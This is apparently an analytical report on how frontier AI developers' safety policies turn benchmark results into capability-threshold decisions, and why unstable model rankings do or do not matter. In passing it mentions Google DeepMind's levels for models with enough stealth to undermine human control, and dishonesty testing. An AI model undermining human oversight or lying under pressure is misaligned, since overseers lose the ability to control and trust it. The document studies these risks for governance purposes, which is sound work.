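# Capability Thresholds in Frontier AI Safety Policies When Model Rankings Are Unstable

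## How a safety policy turns test results into safeguards

A frontier safety policy is a public document in which a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards follow if it finds them. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. The decision about whether a new model has reached a threshold is called the trigger decision, and it rests largely on test results.

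An AI model is a trained program made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until they turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output.

### The if-then form

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains the basic commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are. His worked example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The biological part is enough to show the four steps.

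The developer starts with a threat scenario, an account of how harm could come about. Analysts can work backwards from a disaster to the help an attacker would have needed, or forwards from what models can do to how someone might misuse it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes combining the two as good practice. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In rough outline, the biological scenario is that few people know how to make a biological weapon, an expert adviser would enable many more to try with some hope of success, and anyone with an account could use a model that could stand in for the expert. The scenario only counts if the model adds something that search engines and textbooks do not.

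The developer derives the threshold from the scenario. Karnofsky sets it at the point where a model can interactively advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Real policies word their thresholds in various ways, but like Karnofsky's, they typically describe what a person could do with the model's help rather than a test score.

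The third step, testing, cannot measure the threshold directly. To do so, testers would have to give determined people with no relevant training basic equipment, the internet and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success rate with that of a control group who had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use proxy tests, which provide measurable evidence about the dangerous ability. Karnofsky ranks these by how closely they resemble the direct experiment, starting with the closest. A laboratory study can set novices tasks that mimic the hardest parts of the work using a harmless organism. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which does not measure any model but shows where advice helps most and produces transcripts that testers can use to write quicker tests. The cheapest proxies are sets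 of questions about biology and chemistry, and simple tests of this sort were the most common in 2024.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test many models in the same way. Most benchmarks could easily have been designed differently. For example, a test of laboratory troubleshooting might use multiple-choice or free-text answers, show a photograph of the failed experiment or describe it in words, and allow or forbid web searches. These alternatives are called task variants. They are meant to test the same ability but differ in items, wording, difficulty, tools or scoring. Testers often also run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions so that the model can act over many steps. The same model weights may do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through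 better prompts, further training or better tools. It matters because a model that fails when testers put in little effort may still succeed for a criminal who puts in more.

Cheap tests are much better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability than at showing that it has one. Answering questions about biology is easier than coaching a novice through an entire project, so a model that answers badly, after serious efforts to draw out its best performance, very probably cannot do the coaching. A model that answers well may still be unable to coach, and it may have memorised similar questions from its training data. These tests worked well as long as models failed them. Once models pass, the developer loses its simplest argument that they are below the threshold but gains little evidence that they are above it. Some policies therefore leave a buffer by starting safeguards when tests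 suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

The last step is to put safeguards in place. In Karnofsky's example, one set protects deployment. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors for them, or tries to remove the relevant knowledge from the model, and then has a "red team" of hired attackers look for ways past these measures. Another set protects the model's weights from theft, because anyone who has them can undo the training to refuse. A developer that can provide neither set should not deploy the model or even store it.

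Crossing a capability threshold need not stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a further step, which is to judge whether the model is acceptable with its safeguards in place. A false alarm costs money, delays the release and probably makes the model refuse some questions from honest biologists. A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model with safeguards chosen for a weaker one.

### Why the threshold is usually a capability

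Developers and legislators sometimes base the condition for safeguards on something other than a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the options.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to understand and measure, and more compute has generally meant more capable models. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and many large models are harmless, so the Forum would use compute only as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Act's safety code wrote it for perhaps five to fifteen companies. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, they warned that a threshold that suited a handful of models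 when the Act passed might soon become unsuitable.

A risk threshold would be the most direct. It limits the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aviation has a long record of failures from which to estimate such numbers, and AI does not. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply them anyway. For each route to harm they compute

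expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Subtracting the harm expected without AI, and summing over routes, gives the harm that AI adds. For cyberattacks they could fill in the formula, after a fashion. The baseline they took for damage without AI, about $500 billion a year, comes with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they offered their other inputs as illustrative guesses. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any figure.

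Under outcome thresholds, which Meta adopted in February 2025, the developer lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios leading to them, then assesses whether the model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This also requires comparing the model with whatever else an attacker could use.

Capability thresholds became the most common type because they are more clearly connected to harm than compute thresholds and easier to test than risk thresholds. The ability to explain how to make a lethal pathogen, for instance, has a clearer connection to harm than a count of operations, and a developer can roughly test for it without estimating how many people would try to make one. But capability thresholds leave out the circumstances in which a model is used. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives an example from hacking: a threshold may refer to automated attacks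 on well-defended targets without specifying whether the user is a novice or an expert, which could determine whether the model has reached the threshold.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. OpenAI followed with a test version of its framework later that year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies and to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Four more joined later. By December 2025, when METR updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published a policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

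These were public promises that a company could withdraw, but legislators have since begun to build on them. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each company sets its own thresholds. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

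The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the process in more detail. A company may sign it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier above anything the model has reached. They must also add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies still choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. However, they can no longer adjust that level when a release is due.

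California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. The paper lists how detailed the frameworks must be among the questions still open. By contrast, the federal "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and several leading companies released in autumn 2026, is voluntary (Londono, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

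### How precise the policies are

California can now fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own safety policy. What would count as a violation is still legally unclear, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out, and the policies' vague wording makes violations harder to identify. The paper scores the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantitative thresholds because they relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift (the extra help a model gives an attacker) is meaningful.

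The scores are open to dispute because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, the scoring involved judgment, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the low scores are partly a matter of choice. The criticism that thresholds are vague does not depend on the scoring. Anterola and colleagues, who covered Anthropic's February 2026 revision, reached much the same view by comparing how three leading companies word their thresholds. They found that the thresholds differ in scope and specificity, come with little justification, and often rest on private tests that outsiders cannot check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, and that no standard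 audit exists.

If the policy does not specify how much help is too much, or which tests would reveal it, whoever selects and weighs the tests also partly decides where the threshold lies.

Stelling and colleagues had a small version of the same difficulty with their own scores. They gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a scoreboard that includes safety practices beyond the written policy, gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to what each exercise measured. It has little practical consequence, since no one has to act on the order of two companies in a table.

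Rankings of models also change with what testers measure, and in this case someone has to act on the results. Suppose a developer wants to know whether either of two models could coach the novice. The first does better on written biology questions, but the second moves ahead when testers ask for free text, or give both models a search tool and a different scaffold. The policy requires a yes or no for each model, and it is unclear whether the developer can give an answer that doesn't depend on which test it happened to run.

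## Why ranking models and crossing a threshold are different questions

A sceptic would say that the developer cannot. The sceptic's reasoning consists of five claims:

1. A developer strengthens its safeguards when a model meets a capability threshold.
2. It infers whether the model has met the threshold from scores on a limited set of tests.
3. The order of models on such tests changes from one task variant to another.
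4. If the order changes, the scores do not track a stable ability.
5. So the trigger decision depends on an arbitrary choice of tests.

The sceptic draws a doubtful conclusion from premises that are largely right. Policies do work roughly as described, although developers also weigh expert opinion and other evidence alongside test scores. Model rankings also change, sometimes completely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and found that the four rankings agreed no better than random orderings would.

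### Two models and a line at 60

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more. Real thresholds are rarely numbers, but a number makes the reasoning easier to check. A developer tests two models, A and B, twice each, using a different task variant the second time.

Suppose model A scores 40 and model B scores 35 on one test, then A scores 33 and B scores 41 on a second. The ranking flips, but both models stay at least 19 points below the threshold, so the developer concludes on both tests that neither has crossed it. A flip far above the threshold wouldn't change the decision either, because both models would need the safeguards regardless of which ranked higher.

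Suppose model A scores 65 and model B scores 55 on one test, and they score 52 and 44 on another. A ranks above B both times, but it crosses the threshold only on the first test, so whether it gets the safeguards depends on which test the developer ran.

Finally, suppose A scores 64 and B scores 56 on the first test, but A scores 55 and B scores 63 on the second. Both the ranking and the model that needs safeguards change. A developer that ran only the first test would add safeguards to A and release B without them, while one that ran only the second would do the opposite.

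Ranking instability is therefore not sufficient for an unstable trigger decision, because the low-scoring pair can swap places without consequence. It is not necessary either, because A can lose its crossing while staying ahead. (Comparative triggers, which apply when one model is more capable than another, are an exception, since there the order is what decides.)

Changing the test can affect scores in two ways. The new test may be equally harder for every model, which lowers all the scores without changing their order. Or it may suit one model better than another. An advantage that a model has on some tasks or scaffolds but not others is called an interaction. An interaction changes individual scores and, if large enough, their order. The table splits each change in the example into a part that both models share and a part that moves their scores in opposite directions.

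| First test | Second test | Change shared by both | Further change | Models at 60 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40, B 35 | A 33, B 41 | −0.5 | A −6.5, B +6.5 | none, then none |
| A 65, B 55 | A 52, B 44 | −12 | A −1, B +1 | A, then none |
| A 64, B 56 | A 55, B 63 | −1 | A −8, B +8 | A, then B |

When A falls from 65 to 52, nearly all of the change comes from extra difficulty. The two pairs that swap places have interactions of similar size and hardly any shared change, yet one swap changes neither decision and the other reverses both. The outcomes differ because the two pairs started at different distances from the threshold of 60.

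### Stable order, unstable level

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a set of tasks or a scaffold that shifts every model's score equally can change a threshold decision without changing the ranking. On nine benchmarks for AI agents, they found that scores were consistently less reproducible than rankings.

*K-Bench* (2026) tests models on real scientific requests. Three AI judges ranked 1,602 runs in almost the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. But two judges gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol average scores above 8, while the third, GPT-5.6 Sol itself, gave none of the nine tested models an average above 7.90. If 8 had been a safety threshold, the choice of judge would have determined whether any model crossed it, and the close agreement on rankings would not have revealed this.

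Image recognition has a longer record of model rankings holding steady while scores change. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how researchers built a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet, the field's best-known collection of labelled photographs, only in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) likewise found that changing the mix of data in language tests affected rankings less than absolute performance.

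For many purposes, such as finding out which of two training methods works better, the order of the scores is enough. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires the level. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* separates a relative score, which gives a direction, from an absolute score, which gives a level, and treats the two as claims about which decision a score may support. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that statisticians accordingly use one measure of reliability for rankings and another for cut scores. A model's rank can also change when the model has not. If a competitor releases something stronger, the top-ranked model drops to second but is just as able to coach a novice as before.

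When a test is simply harder, a developer could lower the threshold, as examination boards lower the pass mark for a difficult paper. In the example where both models lost about 12 points, a threshold of 48 on the second test restores the original decisions, since A scores 52 and B scores 44. To find the new threshold, the developer has to run the same models on both variants, or it could mistake a weaker model for a harder test.

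Moving the threshold doesn't help when models A and B have switched sides of 60. If A now scores 55 and B scores 63, any threshold low enough for A to cross is also low enough for B. To this extent the sceptic is right to care about the ranking, because a developer can correct for difficulty only if the models that were above the threshold still outrank those that were below it.

The correction also carries over any mistake in the original 60. As *K-Bench* points out, judges who agree on the order of models may all be wrong about their level. Only experts can provide evidence that a threshold is where an expert would put it. They can do so by writing the scoring criteria for each question, as 262 physicians did for HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

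### Distance from the line

Whether measurement error is likely to put a score on the wrong side of a threshold depends on how large the error is relative to the score's distance from the threshold. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) illustrates this with blood pressure readings from 40 people, each measured three times in a laboratory, at home and at work. Brennan sets a threshold of 120 for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, and divides the typical error by the typical distance between a person's true pressure and the threshold. With two laboratory readings per person, the error is 3.4 units and the distance is 11.7, a ratio of 0.29. With a single reading at home, the ratio is 1.33, so the typical error is larger than the typical distance. Ten readings at home reduce the ratio to 0.41.

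The ratio describes a whole group, but some people in it are easier to classify than others. Almost any reading will correctly classify someone whose true pressure is 160, while even careful measurement leaves doubt about someone at 121. This is why decisions can be more dependable than the scores behind them, as *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Dependability of Individual Cut Scores* (2025) illustrates with a personality questionnaire. Similarly, if switching variants typically moves a model's score by 7 points, a developer can be fairly confident that a model scoring 40 is below a line at 60, but not that a model scoring 55 is.

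So the choice of tests determines the trigger decision, as the sceptic claims, only for models whose scores could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold. Even for those models, the choice may not be arbitrary. If the threat is a novice who can search the web and ask follow-up questions, a free-text test with a search tool resembles that threat more closely than a multiple-choice test does, so the developer has a reason to give the free-text test more weight. The choice is arbitrary when nothing in the threat scenario favours either test. It is worse than arbitrary if the developer chooses after seeing the scores. Outsiders would often struggle to find out whether that had happened, because companies rely so much on the private tests that Anterola and colleagues criticise.

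### What a changed order reveals about ability

The sceptic also claims that if the order changes, the scores do not track a stable ability. There are at least two other explanations.

The ranking of two models can depend on the test even when each model's abilities are stable. Suppose model A knows more biology and model B is better at interpreting photographs of failed experiments. A will lead on written questions and B on questions with photographs, however often the developer repeats the tests.

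Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities behind a large table of scores, gives this explanation some support. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two attempts. Burnell and colleagues, using 29 language models, found three separable but correlated abilities, which they identified as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though the statistical fit fell short of the usual standard. Ilić and Gignac found two factors, one of which contributed to every test. *AI Cartography* (2026) also found one dominant general factor, with smaller components specific to particular benchmarks, and showed that models with equal scores can have different profiles of ability. If there is one large shared ability and several smaller ones, most tests should identify roughly the same models as strong but still rank two models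 of similar overall strength differently.

Disagreement between tests does not prove that they measure separate abilities, though. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* interprets its unrelated rankings as consistent with independent dimensions of safety, but unreliable tests would also produce unrelated rankings. Correlations based on only a few models can also be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across eighteen.

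A developer can tell the explanations apart by repeating each variant with fresh questions. If A wins every written version and B wins every version with photographs, both abilities are stable, and the developer must then decide which one the threat requires. Coaching a novice presumably requires both. If the winner also keeps changing within a variant, that supports the sceptic's view.

The other explanation for unstable rankings is that the models are nearly equal. A bathroom scale that is accurate to within a pound still measures weight, even though it will sometimes put two people of almost the same weight in the wrong order. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by how often they gave harmful answers, using twelve wordings of the instructions to the AI judge. The rankings mostly agreed. The reversals were concentrated among the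 four models in the middle, while the safest and least safe models almost always kept their places. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern among 13 models. Gemma-2-IT was always one of the three safest, and the instability was mostly in the middle of the ranking. These tests measure willingness to do harm rather than the ability to do it, but the same statistical point applies to capability tests, whose scores can separate models that clearly differ even when they cannot order similar ones.

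### When models crowd the line

The sceptic's best reply is that unstable rankings are rarely harmless when the threshold decision is hard. Deciding that a weak model is below the threshold takes little testing. The hard decisions concern the newest models from a handful of companies, and these models tend to be close to each other in capability and close to the next threshold.

There is good evidence that leading models score close together on at least some tests. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects published scores for 34 models released up to March 2026. The top five on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were within 1.3 percentage points of one another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyses 350,000 judgments by AI judges. Among ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 percent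 of the variation in scores on three of four sets of questions. But scores can also be close because they are near the test's maximum. Amin's top five coding models were 9.1 points apart on a test of scientific reasoning.

Models come close to thresholds partly by design. A threshold is most useful when it is set somewhat above what current models can do, and models keep improving, so they approach each threshold in turn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one such case from November 2026. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus for investors that it had met its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's tests and risks dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider the model itself to have met the threshold, "though this assessment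 is uncertain". This is a single case, and the threshold concerns the pace of research more than a test score, but it is the kind of borderline case the sceptic has in mind.

The reply is right about where the hard decisions lie, but it supports the argument from rankings less than it seems to. If model A leads model B by one point, they swap places when A's score falls and B's rises by slightly more than half a point each. Because such small shifts are enough, flips between closely scored models are common and reveal little about how far scores move. A flip between two models that were ten points apart is much more informative, because at least one score must have moved by five points or more.

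A trigger decision is fragile when a model scores close to the threshold, even if the model has no competitors. If a model scores 62 on one variant of a test and 57 on another, and the threshold lies between them, its developer has no clear answer. The developer needs to know how far the score could move under other reasonable tests and how far it is from the threshold. That distance is hard to know when the threshold is a description of an ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Without a cutoff score on the test, a developer cannot tell whether a model that scored 57 is three points short of the threshold or thirty.

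## Thresholds that describe a level of ability

The largest developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do, regardless of its rank among other models. The tests a developer uses as evidence are therefore the only way a change in ranking can affect its decision about whether a model has reached a threshold. Policies differ in how closely they tie the described ability to those tests.

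### What the leading policies describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover new legal duties, and still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI classes a capability as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and as Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For Critical models it also requires safeguards during development, and it would halt further development until it had specified them.

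In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could have managed anyway. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new threat from start to finish without human intervention.

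The Critical level for cybersecurity also has two conditions, and a model reaches the level by meeting either one. The first is that a model with tools can find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about. It must be able to do this without human intervention, for flaws of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that the model can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end when given only a high-level goal. To rule out Critical capability, OpenAI has to show that a model meets neither condition. In August 2026, it concluded that it could not show this for its upcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

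Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons of known types that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher one covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a model meets it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes could do everything from design to release without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

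Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the rate of AI progress doubles or if its models reach a certain level of ability. To reach that level, the models must be able to fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. For most of 2025, Anthropic's policy set a much lower level, the ability to do the work of one entry-level remote researcher.

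Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in force, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimal set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber level similarly requires "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks. An exploratory level for manipulation requires a model that can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. One of the research levels requires a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

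| Threshold | Words that need judgment | Comparison in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High biological and chemical | "meaningful", "enables" | Novices with the model, against novices with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | "many", "hardened", "novel" | None; the model acts without human intervention or from a bare goal |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help", "serious potential" | People with basic training, with the model and without it; no date for "without" |
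| Anthropic, new weapons | "functionally substitute", "world-leading" | A funded team with the model, against one that needs a top specialist and has only the AI of 2023 |
| Anthropic, research staff | "fully substitute", "competitive" | The models, against the company's entire research staff |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | "low to medium resourced", "severe scale" | Attackers with the model, against attackers without any generative AI |
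| Google DeepMind, research | "fully automate", "approximately comparable" | The model, against any Google team that improves AI capabilities |

A dated baseline keeps the level fixed while public tools improve. Amazon's policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, instead sets its threshold at material help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include rival AI models, an unchanged Amazon model could fall back below the threshold when another developer releases an equally helpful one. But dated baselines are hard to test against. A control group in 2026 would have to work as if it were 2021, without AI models, search engines that use them, or anything its members had already learned from either.

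The research thresholds have a similar problem. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with what they could do in 2024. Anthropic gives no baseline year, so as its staff hand over more of their work to models, it becomes harder to say what the models would be substituting for.

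Vague wording can leave a threshold open to very different readings. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High biological level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them, a ten-thousandfold difference. The post also criticizes the High cyber level as vague, and raises the concern that it depends on "automating" attacks, when a model might make human hackers far more dangerous well before it could replace them.

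Google DeepMind's term "expected harm", taken literally, requires the kind of estimates that Anterola and colleagues could not make for biological weapons. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

In April 2026 the company also added lower "tracked" levels. A model reaches one of them when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The burden of proof is therefore on showing that a model falls short, and a weak test makes this harder because it rules out less. Under most thresholds, a weak test that finds nothing makes it easier to conclude that a model falls short.

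### Policies that name a score

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came closer than the three leading companies to publishing cut-off scores for dangerous abilities. Its draft policy of February 2025 (xAI, 2025) listed tests beside blank thresholds, with examples in brackets. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work that use images as well as text, the example was 15 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent.

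xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which followed in August, set two numerical thresholds, neither of which measured a dangerous ability. For release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that knew a great deal about pathogens could still meet the first condition by refusing to discuss them. The framework named the virology test and several other tests of ability but gave no cut-offs for them. The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), kept the same two thresholds.

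Another forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If so, xAI's rule was clear but covered something other than the danger it was meant to limit.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version in effect since 30 June 2026, drops both numbers and names no benchmark or score. xAI now promises to use "effective benchmarks available at the time of evaluation" and to reach "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also writes that frontier models in suitable scaffolds can already give "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and planning attacks. Under Microsoft's policy, a model would reach the High level if it gave meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled attacker's ability to conduct highly disruptive attacks. xAI attaches no such level to the phrase,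 and it is unclear whether the two companies mean the same amount of uplift by "meaningful".

Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, uses a score only to decide when to start testing for dangerous capabilities, which it describes separately. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quoted its policy in December 2025. When a Magic model finishes training with more than 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests are not ready by then, it must halt development.

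That description also contains numbers, but they describe attacks and don't depend on any benchmark. One cyber condition is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new zero-day flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another is that an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Such numbers narrow the range of readings. OpenAI could answer the complaint about its biological level in the same way, by giving the share of novices who must succeed, though this would not make the threshold easier to test.

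A benchmark score is easy to check but depends on details that the benchmark's name leaves out. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8 percent, based on one attempt at each problem from April to June 2024. Harder problems from another period, or several attempts at each, would give a different figure. If a policy fixes the period and the number of attempts, everyone can agree on whether a model has passed 50 percent. However, that threshold applies only to that version of the benchmark, and it becomes less informative once the problems appear in training data.

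This matters little for Magic, because a false alarm only makes the company prepare tests earlier than necessary. The same threshold would be a poor way to decide whether a model needs protection against theft by professional criminals. For that decision, a verbal threshold has the advantage of staying the same when testers replace an outdated benchmark. But the developer must then argue again that the new scores are relevant to the old description, and careful people may disagree about whether they are.

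### From the description to a cut-off score

OpenAI describes in some detail how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Its experts divide making a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and write tests for the information that each stage requires, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the level in question. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous help. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. The framework itself leaves out the details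 of the tests, as the critic of OpenAI's rewrite complains.

A developer that wants to know whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work might compare the model with human experts. Between them, the METR template and xAI's draft give expert and model scores for three tests the developer could use. In ProtocolQA, the model answers multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. In BioLP-bench, it reads a protocol containing a deliberate mistake and must identify the mistake in its own words.

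| Test | Human experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| BioLP-bench, free text | 38.4% | o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, with images | 22.1% | best models of January 2025, 35.4% |

If the cut-off is the average expert's score, the best models exceeded it on the virology test, while o1-preview and o1 fell short on the two protocol tests. This comparison is loose because the models are not all the same. A stricter one uses only GPT-4o, which reached 73 percent of the expert score on ProtocolQA but only 52 percent on BioLP-bench. It would therefore exceed a cut-off set at two-thirds of the expert score on ProtocolQA but not on BioLP-bench.

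Dividing by the expert score corrects for one test being harder than the other, but the disagreement remains. Part of it may come from scoring, since the ProtocolQA figure for GPT-4o is its consensus over 32 attempts and the BioLP-bench figure is for single attempts. But a developer also has to choose a scoring method, and OpenAI's description of meaningful help to novices doesn't settle how many attempts to allow. A novice following a model's advice could easily ask the same question several times, though probably not 32.

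In cybersecurity, the gap between test and threshold is wider. Cybench, one of the tests that xAI formerly named, has 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges in areas such as cryptography and web security. In each, the contestant has to find something the organisers have hidden. A model that solved all 40 would be a capable hacker, but someone would still have to judge how such puzzles compare with a defended bank or power company before concluding that the model could break into "many hardened real-world critical systems".

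Imperfect elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its most capable settings and in the best scaffolds available, but still treats the result as a lower bound on its real-world ability because scaffolds and prompts keep improving. The critic replies that such testing is meant to find an upper bound, and that a developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much better elicitation could raise the score. OpenAI's framework has no such buffer. A model just below an indicative threshold might therefore cross it when somebody writes a better scaffold, even if the test, the cut-off and the model weights stay the same.

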